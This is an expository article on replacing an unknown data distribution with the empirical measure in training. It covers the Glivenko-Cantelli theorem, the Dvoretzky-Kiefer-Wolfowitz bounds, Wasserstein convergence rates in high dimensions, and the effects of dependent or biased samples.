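# Replacing an unknown data distribution with the uniform distribution over its samples: what the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem justifies in training

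## The substitution and the claim made for it

The empirical measure of a data set is the probability distribution that gives equal weight to each sample. Training uses it in place of the unknown distribution that the samples came from.

Training needs a substitute because its goal is an average. A model has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell_\theta(x)$ records how badly the model does on a data point $x$. The aim is to choose $\theta$ so that the loss is small on average over a distribution $P$, which might be the distribution of photographs that people take or of sentences that they write:

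$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\ell_\theta(x)].$$

There is no formula for the probability of a photograph, so nobody can compute this average. What people do have is a list of $n$ examples, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and they minimize the average over the list instead:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(x_i).$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on generators that turn random noise into data by gradual steps, sets up generative modelling with an unknown data distribution and a finite set of samples from it. A standard loss is the negative logarithm of the model's density at a data point $x$. Averaging this loss over the samples instead of over the data distribution gives an objective that a computer can evaluate without evaluating the true density.

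Some researchers justify the substitution by citing the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem, which goes back to separate 1933 papers by Glivenko and Cantelli. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2019) does so in a few lines that many readers would read without objecting. Those lines contain more than one claim, and separating the claims requires some definitions.

### The list as a distribution

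Samples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when they all come from the same distribution $P$ and none depends on the others. Most theory assumes this, but real data often violate it somewhat. For example, consecutive frames of a video are far from independent.

The empirical measure $P_n$ gives any set $A$ the fraction of the samples that lie in it:

$$P_n(A)=\frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } x_i\in A}{n}.$$

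*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) opens its account of deep learning with the same construction, then introduces a random variable that follows the empirical distribution $P_n$. This treats the finite training set as a distribution that one can draw from. Drawing from $P_n$ means picking a number between 1 and $n$ at random and returning the sample with that number.

The distribution $P_n$ is uniform over positions in the list of samples, not over the distinct values. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution on two points, $P(A)=5/7$ and $P(B)=2/7$, and seven draws that come out as A, A, A, A, A, B, B. Each entry in the list has weight 1/7. Since A occurs five times and B twice, $P_n$ gives A 5/7 and B 2/7. A distribution uniform over the values would give each of them 1/2 and lose the list's information about how common they are.

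In this example $P_n$ equals $P$ exactly, because the list is the one Zhong and colleagues describe as ideal. Seven actual draws produce exactly five As only about 32 percent of the time. About one list in ten contains no B, and $P_n$ then gives B probability zero. So $P_n$ is random, and a different week of data collection could have produced a different one.

A training program usually draws small batches at random from the list, so each batch is a sample from $P_n$ rather than a fresh sample from $P$. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (Li and Malik, 2018) shows that, with the list held fixed, the average over a batch is an unbiased estimate of the average under $P_n$. If the list is seven As, for example, no batch drawn from it will contain a B. The batch average is an unbiased estimate of the average under $P$ only if one also averages over the collection of the data, which happens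 only once.

### Distribution functions, densities and atoms

When the data are single numbers, $P$ can be described by its distribution function $F$, where $F(t)$ is the probability of a value at or below $t$. The samples also have a distribution function $F_n$, where $F_n(t)$ is the fraction of them at or below $t$. For the samples 2, 3, 3, 7, $F_n$ is 0 below 2, 1/4 from 2 up to 3, 3/4 from 3 up to 7, and 1 from 7 on. It rises by $1/n$ at each sample, or by $2/n$ where two samples coincide. Every distribution on the line, smooth or not, has a distribution function, so $F_n$ and $F$ can be compared at every $t$.

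Densities are more demanding. A density $p$ is a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region:

$$P(A)=\int_A p(x)\,dx.$$

Not every distribution has a density. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, recall the exact condition, which for ordinary densities is that every set of zero length (or area, or volume) must also have probability zero. The value of a density is a probability per unit of length, area or volume, not a probability, so it changes with the unit and can exceed 1. For example, a length that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 centimetres has density 0.1 per centimetre, or 10 per metre.

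An atom is a single point with positive probability. A distribution with a density has no atoms, because a single point has zero length. The empirical measure puts all of its probability on at most $n$ points, so it consists entirely of atoms and has no density.

An observation in *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows how much the two cases differ. If $P$ has a density, a new data point drawn from it has probability zero of coinciding with any training point, however large the training set, but if the possible data points are countable, as finite strings of letters are, that probability is always positive.

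When the distribution has a density $p$, the samples never repeat (except with probability zero), so each has weight exactly $1/n$, whether it is at the peak of $p$ or far out in its tail. Only the spacing of the samples contains information about where $p$ is high, because they are closer together there, whereas in the seven-draw example the information was in the weights.

### Three distances between distributions

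Saying that $P_n$ comes close to $P$ requires a measure of closeness. Three are in common use, each defined for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It lies between 0 and 1.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average under $P$ of the log ratio of the two probabilities. For distributions made of atoms it is

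$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

and for distributions with densities an integral takes the place of the sum. If $Q$ gives probability zero to something that $P$ allows, the divergence is infinite. It is also not symmetric, so that swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the answer.

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a heap of earth. A transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much earth goes from each place $x$ to each place $y$ so that the heap $P$ becomes the heap $Q$, and the distance is the average length of the journey under the best plan:

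$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

Let $P$ have two atoms, at 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2. Let $Q$ have atoms at 0.01 and 1.01, with the same probabilities. The two would look identical on a plot at ordinary scale.

The total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the set $\{0, 1\}$ has probability 1 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is infinite because its term at $x=0$ has 1/2 divided by 0 inside the logarithm, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is infinite for the same reason. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. Moving each half of the mass 0.01 to the right turns $P$ into $Q$, and no plan can move the mass a smaller average distance, because the mean of $P$ is 0.5, the mean of $Q$ is 0.51, and moving mass by an average distance $d$ shifts the mean by at most $d$.

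So the same two distributions are almost equal, as different as possible, or infinitely far apart, depending on the measure. At a shift of one millionth, the Wasserstein distance is one millionth, while the other two measures keep the same values and drop to zero only when the shift is exactly zero. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the total variation distance between two single atoms is 1 unless they coincide, and calls this distance too crude for such comparisons. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calculates the Wasserstein distance between single atoms at 0 and 10 as 10, the distance between the two points.

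The effect also occurs for distributions without atoms. Arjovsky and colleagues compare the uniform distribution on a vertical line segment in the plane with a copy shifted sideways by $\theta$. The Wasserstein distance between them is $|\theta|$, but for every nonzero $\theta$ the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite.

The table sets the shifted atoms beside two other pairs, with natural logarithms for the KL divergence.

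| $P$ | $Q$ | TV | KL of $P$ from $Q$ | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 at 0, 1/2 at 1 | 1/2 at 0.01, 1/2 at 1.01 | 1 | infinite | 0.01 |
| 1/2 at 0, 1/2 at 1 | 0.6 at 0, 0.4 at 1 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.1 |
| everything at 0 | 0.99 at 0, 0.01 at 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 10 |

In the middle row, as with the As and Bs, the atoms stay in place and only their weights change, and all three numbers are modest. The last row shows the opposite pattern from the first. One percent of the mass moves very far, which adds little to the total variation but accounts for most of the Wasserstein distance.

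The three distances can still be ranked by strength if the data live in a bounded region (strictly, a compact one). Arjovsky and colleagues prove that convergence in KL divergence implies convergence in total variation, which in turn implies convergence in Wasserstein distance. The shifted atoms show that convergence in Wasserstein distance does not imply convergence in total variation. A proof of convergence in Wasserstein distance is therefore the weakest of the three results, and it does not settle whether the distributions converge in the other two distances.

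The Glivenko-Cantelli theorem uses another measure, the largest vertical gap between $F_n$ and $F$. With i.i.d. samples, this gap tends to zero with probability 1 as $n$ grows. *Submultiplicative Glivenko-Cantelli and Uniform Convergence of Revenues* (2017) presents the theorem as an answer to the basic machine learning task of learning an unknown distribution from samples, for distributions over the real numbers.

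### What the sentence claims

Zhong and colleagues wanted to train a group of generators that together cover all of the data. Their procedure, as first stated, starts by giving each point $x$ the weight $p(x)$, the density of $P$ at that point. Since $p(x)$ is unknown for real data, they cite the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem to argue that the uniform distribution over the samples "will converge to P" as the number of samples grows. They conclude that "we do not need to know the probability density", because each sample is treated as having a finite and uniform probability. The version of the procedure that runs on data gives each of the $n$ samples a starting weight of $1/n$.

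The first claim is that the samples approach $P$. This claim involves only $P_n$ and $P$, not the model, and the shifted atoms show why it is incomplete until "approach" is defined. It also depends on the space. The 1933 theorem concerns numbers on a line, whereas a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the size Arjovsky and colleagues used in their experiments, is a list of 12,288 numbers. Images require an extension of the theorem, stated for a specific class of sets or functions.

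The further claim that training may use the samples in place of $P$ requires average losses under $P_n$ to be close to average losses under $P$. They must be close for more than one model fixed in advance, because training chooses its model using the same samples and tends to choose one that happens to do well on them. Li and Malik describe the replacement as "seemingly innocuous" and argue that, for one family of generators, it invalidates the standard theoretical account of what training achieves.

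The claim that weights of $1/n$ can stand in for densities is different, because $1/n$ cannot directly approximate $p(x)$. A density is probability per unit of volume and varies from place to place, while $1/n$ is a probability and is the same at every sample. As $n$ grows, $1/n$ tends to zero everywhere, even at the peaks of $p$. The example with A and B doesn't show this problem, because a distribution on two points puts all its probability on individual points and has no density. In that case, the total weight of the samples equal to A does tend to $P(A)$.

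The weights still describe the list correctly, since they are exactly the weights of $P_n$, and any result proved with them holds for $P_n$. Extending a result to $P$ takes a further argument, and the argument needed depends on whether the result is about averages, the probabilities of regions, or the density at a point.

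## How closely the samples approximate the distribution

Write $D_n$ for the largest vertical gap between $F_n$ and $F$:

$$D_n=\sup_{t}|F_n(t)-F(t)|.$$

By the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem, $D_n\to0$ with probability 1 when the samples are i.i.d. Gaenssler and Wellner credit Glivenko with the proof for continuous $F$ and Cantelli with the extension to every $F$, including those with jumps (*Glivenko–Cantelli Theorems*, *Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences*, 2006).

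### From one point to all points

For a fixed $t$, each independent sample falls at or below $t$ with probability $F(t)$, so $nF_n(t)$ is binomial with $n$ trials and success probability $F(t)$. Therefore $F_n(t)$ has mean $F(t)$ and variance $F(t)(1-F(t))/n$. By the strong law of large numbers, $F_n(t)\to F(t)$ with probability 1 as $n\to\infty$.

This does not yet show that $D_n$ converges to zero. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 7* illustrate the difficulty with a function $g_n$ that equals 1 at $x=n$ and 0 everywhere else. At any fixed $x$, $g_n(x)$ is 0 once $n$ has passed $x$, so the functions converge to zero at every point. But the largest value of $g_n$ is always 1, because the spike moves without shrinking. The error of $F_n$ could in principle also converge to zero at every $t$ while remaining large somewhere for every $n$.

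A second problem is that "with probability 1" allows each $t$ its own exceptional set of outcomes with probability zero. There are uncountably many values of $t$, and the union of uncountably many such sets can have positive probability.

The proof avoids both problems by applying the law of large numbers at only finitely many points. Suppose first that $F$ is continuous, and choose 99 points $t_1,\dots,t_{99}$ at which $F$ equals $0.01, 0.02, \dots, 0.99$. These points are quantiles of $F$, with 1 percent of the probability between each neighbouring pair.

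Ninety-nine exceptional sets together still have probability zero. So, with probability 1, there is some $n$ from which $F_n$ stays within 0.005 of $F$ at all 99 points. Now take any other $t$, lying between $t_j$ and $t_{j+1}$. Neither $F_n$ nor $F$ ever decreases, hence

$$F_n(t)\le F_n(t_{j+1})\le F(t_{j+1})+0.005=F(t_j)+0.015\le F(t)+0.015.$$

The same steps with $t_j$ give $F_n(t)\ge F(t)-0.015$. The argument also works to the left of $t_1$ and to the right of $t_{99}$, using the values 0 and 1 at the ends of the line. So $D_n$ is at most 0.015 from that $n$ on. With $m$ levels in place of 100, the bound is $1/m$ plus an error at the grid points that tends to zero as $n$ grows. Each whole number $m$ has an exceptional set of probability zero, and the union of these countably many sets also has probability zero, so $D_n\to0$ with probability one.

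If $F$ has jumps, it may skip some of the levels. An atom with probability 0.3 skips about thirty of them when $m = 100$. We therefore let $t_j$ be the first point where $F$ is at least $j/m$, and consider both the probability of a value at or below $t_j$ and the probability of a value strictly below it. The law of large numbers applies to both. $F$ rises by at most $1/m$ from $t_j$ up to but not including $t_{j+1}$, because this range excludes any jump at $t_{j+1}$, so the earlier inequalities still hold.

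Monotonicity excludes the moving spike, which rises and then falls, but it is not enough on its own. A step from 0 to 1 at $x=n$ never decreases, and as $n$ grows it converges to zero at every point while its largest value stays at 1. All of its probability escapes to infinity. The grid prevents this because 98 percent of the probability of $F$ lies between the fixed points $t_1$ and $t_{99}$, and $F_n$ converges at both.

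### How many samples it takes

The theorem describes a limit and gives no error for any particular $n$. In 1956 Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound that does, with an unspecified constant in front, and in 1990 Massart showed that the constant can be 2:

$$\mathbb{P}(D_n>\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The Carnegie Mellon notes use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded variables, to derive a bound for a single $t$ chosen in advance. This bound has the same right-hand side as the bound for all $t$ at once, so guaranteeing the result for all $t$ takes no more samples than guaranteeing it for one.

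The *Encyclopedia of Statistical Sciences* gives 58 as a constant that works in the bound and calls the smallest one unknown, although Massart had already proved that it is 2. For an error of 0.04 with 90 percent confidence, the constant 58 leads to 1,989 samples and the constant 2 to 937. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) traces the best constant to a 1958 conjecture by Birnbaum and McCarty. Massart proved the one-sided bound, for $F_n$ exceeding $F$, except at very small deviations, which Reeve's proof also covers.

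Solving for $n$ gives the sample size for an error $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes $\ln 40/0.0002$, or about 18,400 samples. Halving the error to 0.005 takes four times as many, about 73,800. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent at a fixed error only about doubles the number. The inequality also gives a band around $F_n$ that contains the whole of $F$ with the chosen confidence, and *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses it this way. With 1,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, the band extends 0.043 above and below $F_n$.

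None of these figures depends on $F$. $D_n$ measures a vertical gap, and stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis leaves every vertical gap unchanged because the samples and the curve move together. When $F$ is continuous, replacing every value $x$ by $F(x)$ turns the samples into uniform draws between 0 and 1. So $D_n$ has the same probability distribution for every continuous $F$, as Kolmogorov published in 1933. Jumps in $F$ only remove some of the heights at which a gap could occur, so they cannot increase $D_n$.

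Nor is the bound wasteful. Kolmogorov also found the limiting distribution of $D_n$ for continuous $F$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\sqrt n\,D_n>\lambda)\;\longrightarrow\;2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{k+1}e^{-2k^2\lambda^2}.$$

The first term of the sum is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound with Massart's constant. At the 95 percent level, the remaining terms change the probability by less than one in a million, so for continuous $F$, 18,400 is close to the number of samples needed.

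The inequality also implies the theorem. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, the bounds have a finite sum over all $n$, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma $D_n$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ only finitely often. As a single list of samples grows, the peaks of $D_n$ shrink slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. According to the encyclopedia entry, they are at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{2\ln\ln n/n}$ in the limit, and the extra factor $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ grows extremely slowly.

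An absolute error of 0.01 can be large relative to the probability of a rare event. Suppose that values below some $t$ have probability 0.001. A list of 18,400 samples will contain about 18 of them, and $F_n(t)$ has a standard deviation of about 0.00023, which is far smaller than 0.01 but still 23 percent of the probability being estimated. Reeve proves a version of the inequality that bounds the absolute error more tightly where $F$ is near 0 or 1, but the relative error in the tails remains large because so few samples land there.

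### Which quantities inherit the convergence

The probability of an interval is the difference between two values of $F$, so if $D_n$ is at most 0.01, the fraction of samples in every interval is within 0.02 of the interval's true probability. For a union of $k$ intervals, the error is at most $2kD_n$, a bound that weakens as $k$ grows. No bound of this kind holds for arbitrary sets.

Samples can also be used to compare two populations. Let $X$ come from $F$ and $Y$ from another distribution $G$, and estimate the probability that $X\le Y$ by the fraction of sample pairs with $X\le Y$. The encyclopedia entry shows that the error is at most the vertical gap for $F$ plus the vertical gap for $G$.

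According to the Carnegie Mellon University notes, any quantity computed from the samples' distribution converges to its value under $F$ if a small enough vertical change in $F$ always produces a small change in the quantity.

Most quantiles meet this condition. If $D_n$ is at most 0.01, the sample median lies between the true 49th and 51st percentiles, so it is accurate when those percentiles are close together. A quantile fails the condition when the distribution function is flat at that quantile's level. For example, suppose a variable is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Its distribution function equals 1/2 from 0 up to 1, and the sample median is 0 when at least half of the samples are zeros and 1 otherwise. The sample median never stops switching between 0 and 1 as the number of samples grows, even though $D_n$ tends to zero.

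If a variable is confined to an interval of length $L$, the error of its sample mean is at most $L\cdot D_n$, because the mean equals the interval's upper endpoint minus the area under the distribution function over the interval. Without a limit on the range, the error in the mean can be arbitrarily large even when the vertical gap between the distribution functions is tiny. For example, a distribution with probability $1/k$ at $k^2$ and the rest at 0 has mean $k$, but its vertical gap from a single atom at 0 is $1/k$. As $k$ grows, the gap tends to zero while the mean grows without limit.

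Sample means can still be reliable, because the law of large numbers applies to them directly when the true mean exists and is finite. But that is a separate theorem, and its condition can fail. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has no mean, and the average of a million draws from it is as widely scattered as a single draw. The same 18,400 samples still estimate its distribution function to within 0.01.

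### More than one dimension

For data with several coordinates, such as images, "at or below" has no single natural meaning, and whether the samples converge depends on which regions one compares. According to the encyclopedia entry, the largest error over all boxes with sides parallel to the axes tends to zero for every distribution $P$, and the same is true for all half-spaces and for all balls.

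Uniform convergence can fail for convex sets. If $P$ is the uniform distribution on a circle (the curve, not the disc inside it), the polygon with its corners at the samples is convex and contains every sample, so $P_n$ gives it probability 1. The polygon meets the circle only at its $n$ corners, so $P$ gives it probability 0. The error is therefore 1 for every $n$. The theorem for convex sets rules this out by requiring that the part of $P$ without atoms give probability zero to the boundary of every convex set.

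In 1958, Varadarajan proved a convergence result that doesn't require choosing regions. If the data live in a separable metric space, then with probability 1 the empirical measure converges weakly to $P$, which means that for every bounded continuous function $f$, the average of $f$ over the samples tends to its average under $P$. A metric space has a distance between any two points, and it is separable if some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. The space of lists of $d$ real numbers is separable for every $d$, and so are many infinite-dimensional spaces.

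For one function $f$, this is again the law of large numbers. But there are uncountably many bounded continuous functions, each with its own exceptional set. The notes *The Glivenko-Cantelli theorem* handle this with an idea similar to the grid of quantiles. On a separable space, one can choose a countable list of test functions such that if the averages converge for every function on the list, they converge for all bounded continuous functions. The law of large numbers is then needed for only countably many functions.

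Those notes call Varadarajan's result the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem, and according to the encyclopedia entry, statisticians commonly use the name for any theorem in which $P_n$ comes to resemble $P$. So a theorem with that name does cover images, the case for which Zhong and colleagues cite it, but its conclusion is weaker than that of the 1933 theorem. It doesn't bound the largest error over all the functions, and it gives no rate. For any single $f$ the typical error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but for each $n$ there are other functions for which the samples give a large error.

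### The rate in Wasserstein distance

Measuring the rate of weak convergence requires a distance that tends to zero exactly when weak convergence occurs, as the Wasserstein distance does on a bounded region. The Wasserstein distance is also the largest difference between the averages of $f$ under the two distributions, over all functions $f$ that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) uses this description throughout. In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance equals the area between the two distribution functions, while $D_n$ is the largest vertical gap between them.

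For distributions on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, Chewi and colleagues prove that the expected Wasserstein distance between $P_n$ and $P$ is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt d\cdot\begin{cases}n^{-1/2}&d=1\\(\log n/n)^{1/2}&d=2\\n^{-1/d}&d\ge3\end{cases}$$

and that in general these rates cannot be improved. With the rate $n^{-1/d}$, halving the error takes $2^d$ times the data. In 10 dimensions that is 1,024 times.

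The slow rate comes from empty space. Let $P$ be uniform on the cube, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. The places within distance $r$ of a given sample then form a small cube of volume $(2r)^d$. The $n$ small cubes cover a volume of at most $n(2r)^d$, and everything outside them is further than $r$ from every sample. Since $P_n$ has probability only at the samples, a transport plan must carry each bit of $P$ at least as far as the nearest one. Adding this up over all $r$ gives

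$$W(P_n,P)\ \ge\ \int_0^{R}\bigl(1-n(2r)^d\bigr)\,dr=\frac{d}{d+1}\cdot\frac12\,n^{-1/d},\qquad R=\tfrac12 n^{-1/d}.$$

The bound holds for any distribution on $n$ points, whether the points are sampled at random or placed and weighted as well as possible. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, find it surprising that random samples often achieve the same rate as the best possible placement.

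The upper bound comes from an explicit transport plan. We divide the cube into $2^d$ cubes of half the width, divide each of those in the same way, and continue. Within each of the smallest cells, we match as much of the mass of $P_n$ with that of $P$ as possible, which moves mass a distance of at most $\sqrt d$ times the cell's width. We then match what remains within the next larger cells, and so on up to the whole cube.

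The cost depends on how much mass remains unmatched at each stage. Among $K$ cells, chance alone leaves a total mismatch of about $\sqrt{K/n}$. At width $2^{-j}$ there are $2^{dj}$ cells, so this stage contributes about

$$2^{-j}\sqrt{2^{dj}/n}=2^{j(d/2-1)}\,n^{-1/2}.$$

In one dimension, the contributions shrink as the cells get finer, so the coarse stages dominate and the total is of order $n^{-1/2}$. In three or more dimensions, the contributions grow and the finest stage dominates. It is best to stop refining when there are about as many cells as samples, which makes each cell about $n^{-1/d}$ wide. In two dimensions, all stages contribute equally, which produces the logarithm. The plan gives $\log n/\sqrt n$ in this case, slightly worse than the correct rate, which Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády found in 1984.

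The bounds also depend on constants, which Fournier (2022) calculated explicitly in *Convergence of the Empirical Measure in Expected Wasserstein Distance*. The bound is $3.72\,n^{-1/3}$ in three dimensions and $1.82\,n^{-1/9}$ in nine, for example, again measuring distance by the largest coordinate difference. The table converts these bounds into the number of samples for an expected distance of 0.1 on a cube of side 1. The last column comes from the empty-space bound.

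| Dimension | Samples that suffice for every distribution on the cube | Points below which 0.1 is impossible for the uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51,000 | 53 |
| 5 | 4 million | 1,260 |
| 7 | 800 million | 30,700 |
| 9 | 220 billion | 757,000 |

The two columns are far apart even though both follow the rate $n^{-1/d}$. In nine dimensions the constants are 1.82 and 0.45, which differ by a factor of about four. The amount of data needed grows with the ninth power of the constant, so this uncertainty about the constant makes the amount of data uncertain by a factor of more than 200,000.

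Chewi and colleagues show that for any procedure that estimates $P$ from $n$ samples, there is a distribution on the cube for which the expected error is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$. Better rates require assumptions about $P$, such as a smooth density.

On an unbounded space, heavy tails can slow the convergence further. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the Rate of Convergence in Wasserstein Distance of the Empirical Measure*, describe a distribution $P$ whose density falls off like $|x|^{-q-d}$. There is a fair chance that no sample lies beyond distance $n^{1/q}$ from the origin, although $P$ has a probability of order $1/n$ beyond twice that distance. This mass must then move at least $n^{1/q}$ to reach any sample, which adds at least order $n^{1/q-1}$ to the Wasserstein distance. For $q=1.25$ this contribution shrinks only like $n^{-0.2}$, more slowly than the $n^{-1/3}$ rate for a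 bounded distribution in three dimensions.

### Data with less structure than their dimension suggests

Taken literally, the rate for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels would be $n^{-1/12288}$. Halving the error would require multiplying the number of samples by a number with 3,700 digits. If images filled the space of possible pixel values, no collection of them could be representative in this sense.

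The data need not fill the space. If $P$ has just two atoms, at $a$ and $b$, the only error is in their weights, as with the As and Bs. Fournier and Guillin note that the Wasserstein distance is then of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any number of dimensions. Weed and Bach show that the rate in general depends on how many small balls it takes to cover nearly all of the probability. If about $\varepsilon^{-s}$ balls of diameter $\varepsilon$ are enough, the rate is essentially $n^{-1/s}$ for $s>2$, whatever the number of coordinates. Data on a smooth five-dimensional surface inside the 12,288-dimensional space would need 32 times as many samples to halve the error.

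Real data would hardly lie exactly on such a surface, since a little sensor noise in every pixel is enough to spread them through all the dimensions. Weed and Bach therefore also study distributions that are only approximately simple. If $P$ lies within $m$ balls of radius $\Delta$, in a space of diameter at most 1, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,W(P_n,P)\le12\sqrt{m/n}\qquad\text{as long as } n\le \frac{m}{(2\Delta)^2}.$$

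With 10 clusters of radius 0.001, the fast rate lasts up to 2.5 million samples, when the expected error is at most 0.024. The shape of the clusters in all their dimensions can slow the convergence only after that. A similar result holds for data near a low-dimensional set. The samples converge at the rate for data on the set itself until there are enough of them to resolve the thickness around it.

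This is the most favourable reading of the substitution for images, but it depends on photographs having a low intrinsic dimension. The theorems derive a fast convergence rate from that assumption without showing that it is true.

### Distances that discount fine detail

Comparing the distributions on fewer functions can also remove the dimension from the convergence rate. For any one function $f$, the expected squared error of its sample average is its variance under $P$ divided by $n$, in every dimension. The Wasserstein distance converges slowly because it takes the worst case over a very large set of functions, including ones that vary at the scale of the gaps between samples. At the other extreme, Chewi and colleagues consider only linear functions. The resulting measure converges at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, but it compares only the means, so it is zero for any two distributions with the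 same mean, even if they are otherwise very different.

Iyer and Venkatraman (2025), in *Convergence of Empirical Measures for I.I.D. Samples in $W^{-\alpha,p}$*, work between these extremes, with distances known as negative Sobolev norms. To compute one, blur the difference $P_n-P$ with Gaussians of every width up to a fixed limit, measure the size of what is left at each width, and combine the results with weights that make the narrow blurs count less. A larger $\alpha$ discounts fine detail more heavily, and $p$ sets how the sizes are averaged. Their December 2025 result is that

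$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}\,\|P_n-P\|^p\bigr)^{1/p}\le\frac{C\,d^{1/p}\sqrt p}{\sqrt n}\,\|\delta_0\|,$$

where $\delta_0$ is a single atom at the origin and $C$ is one number for all distributions, dimensions and values of $p$. The exponent of $n$ is $1/2$ in every dimension, and heavy tails do no harm.

For $p=2$ they have an exact formula in place of the bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|P_n-P\|^2=\frac{\|\delta_0\|^2-\|P\|^2}{n}.$$

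So with 10,000 samples, the typical error is at most 1 percent of the norm of a single atom, whether the data has 3 dimensions or 12,288. The error has to be compared with that norm because the norm shrinks as the dimension rises, so a small distance does not by itself show that the samples approximate the distribution well. Their definition gives $\|\delta_0\|^2=(8\pi)^{-d/2}/(\alpha-d/2)$, which for $d=10$ and $\alpha=6$ makes the norm of an atom about 0.0003.

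The condition on $\alpha$ also depends on the dimension, since $\alpha$ must exceed $d(p-1)/p$, which is 6,144 for $p=2$ and the 64 by 64 images. The distance then compares averages of functions with more than 6,144 controlled derivatives, which are far too smooth to register a sharp edge in a photograph. For smaller $\alpha$, the norm of an atom and the distance from $P_n$ to $P$ are both infinite. In that case, Iyer and Venkatraman first smooth the samples with a Gaussian. This recovers the factor $1/\sqrt n$, but the constant in front grows without limit as the smoothing gets narrower, and the smoothing adds an error that more samples do not reduce.

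### When the samples are not i.i.d.

All the rates so far assume independent draws from $P$. Tucker proved in 1959 that, even without independence, $F_n$ converges uniformly with probability 1 if the samples form a stationary sequence, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. If the sequence is also ergodic, which means roughly that one long run shows every kind of behaviour in its true proportion, $F_n$ converges to $F$, the distribution function of each sample.

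When samples are dependent, the guarantee about how closely $n$ of them approximate the distribution no longer holds. Suppose each frame of a video repeats the previous value with probability 0.99 and is otherwise a fresh draw from $P$. Every frame has distribution $P$ and the sequence is ergodic, so $F_n$ still converges to the true distribution function. But in a long recording the variance of $F_n(t)$ is $(1+0.99)/(1-0.99)=199$ times what it would be for independent draws, so 18,400 frames give only the precision of about 92 independent samples. Matching the precision of 18,400 independent samples would take about 3.7 million frames.

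A repeat probability closer to 1 increases the factor further, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every ergodic sequence. If the probability is exactly 1, all frames equal the first one and the sequence is no longer ergodic. $F_n$ is then a single step at a random place for every $n$, which is the kind of random limit Tucker's theorem allows. Recovering a rate requires assuming that the dependence fades quickly enough. Fournier and Guillin extend their Wasserstein distance bounds in this way to sequences whose correlations die out and to certain Markov chains, in which each draw depends only on the one before.

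If the samples are independent but the $i$-th one has its own distribution function $F^{(i)}$, then $F_n$ always approaches the average of $F^{(1)},\dots,F^{(n)}$, according to the encyclopedia entry. So if 80 percent of a data set's samples come from one source and 20 percent from another, its empirical distribution converges to a mixture in those proportions, even if the proportions in the world are different.

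Biased selection has the same effect. Suppose that $P$ is the distribution of interest, but a value $x$ enters the data set only with probability $r(x)$. The samples are then i.i.d. draws from a different distribution $Q$, with

$$Q(A)=\frac{\int_A r(x)\,dP(x)}{\int r(x)\,dP(x)}.$$

Let $P$ give A probability 5/7 and B probability 2/7, and let As be twice as likely as Bs to enter the data. Then $Q$, the distribution of the collected data, gives A probability 5/6, and the fraction of As in the list tends to 5/6. The theorem and its rate still hold with $Q$ in place of $P$, so with 18,400 samples the fraction is within 0.01 of 5/6 with at least 95 percent confidence. The fraction's error as an estimate of 5/7 settles at about 0.12, and collecting more data in the same way will not reduce it. The bias is undetectable from the list alone, because an unbiased sample from a population with five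 As to every B would look the same.

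## Why training can run on the samples

Training compares models by their average loss, which requires a weaker condition than convergence of the sample distribution to $P$ in total variation or even in Wasserstein distance. A model's average loss under $P$ is its population risk $R(\theta)$, and its average loss over the samples is its empirical risk $R_n(\theta)$.

Empirical risk minimization chooses the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the smallest empirical risk. In classification, a data point is an input and its label, and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so $R$ is the error rate on new inputs. For the loss $-\log p_\theta(x)$, minimizing the empirical risk is the same as maximum likelihood, as Marcondes and Peixoto (2023) note in *Distribution-Free Deviation Bounds and the Role of Domain Knowledge in Learning*.

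### One model, and the model that training picks

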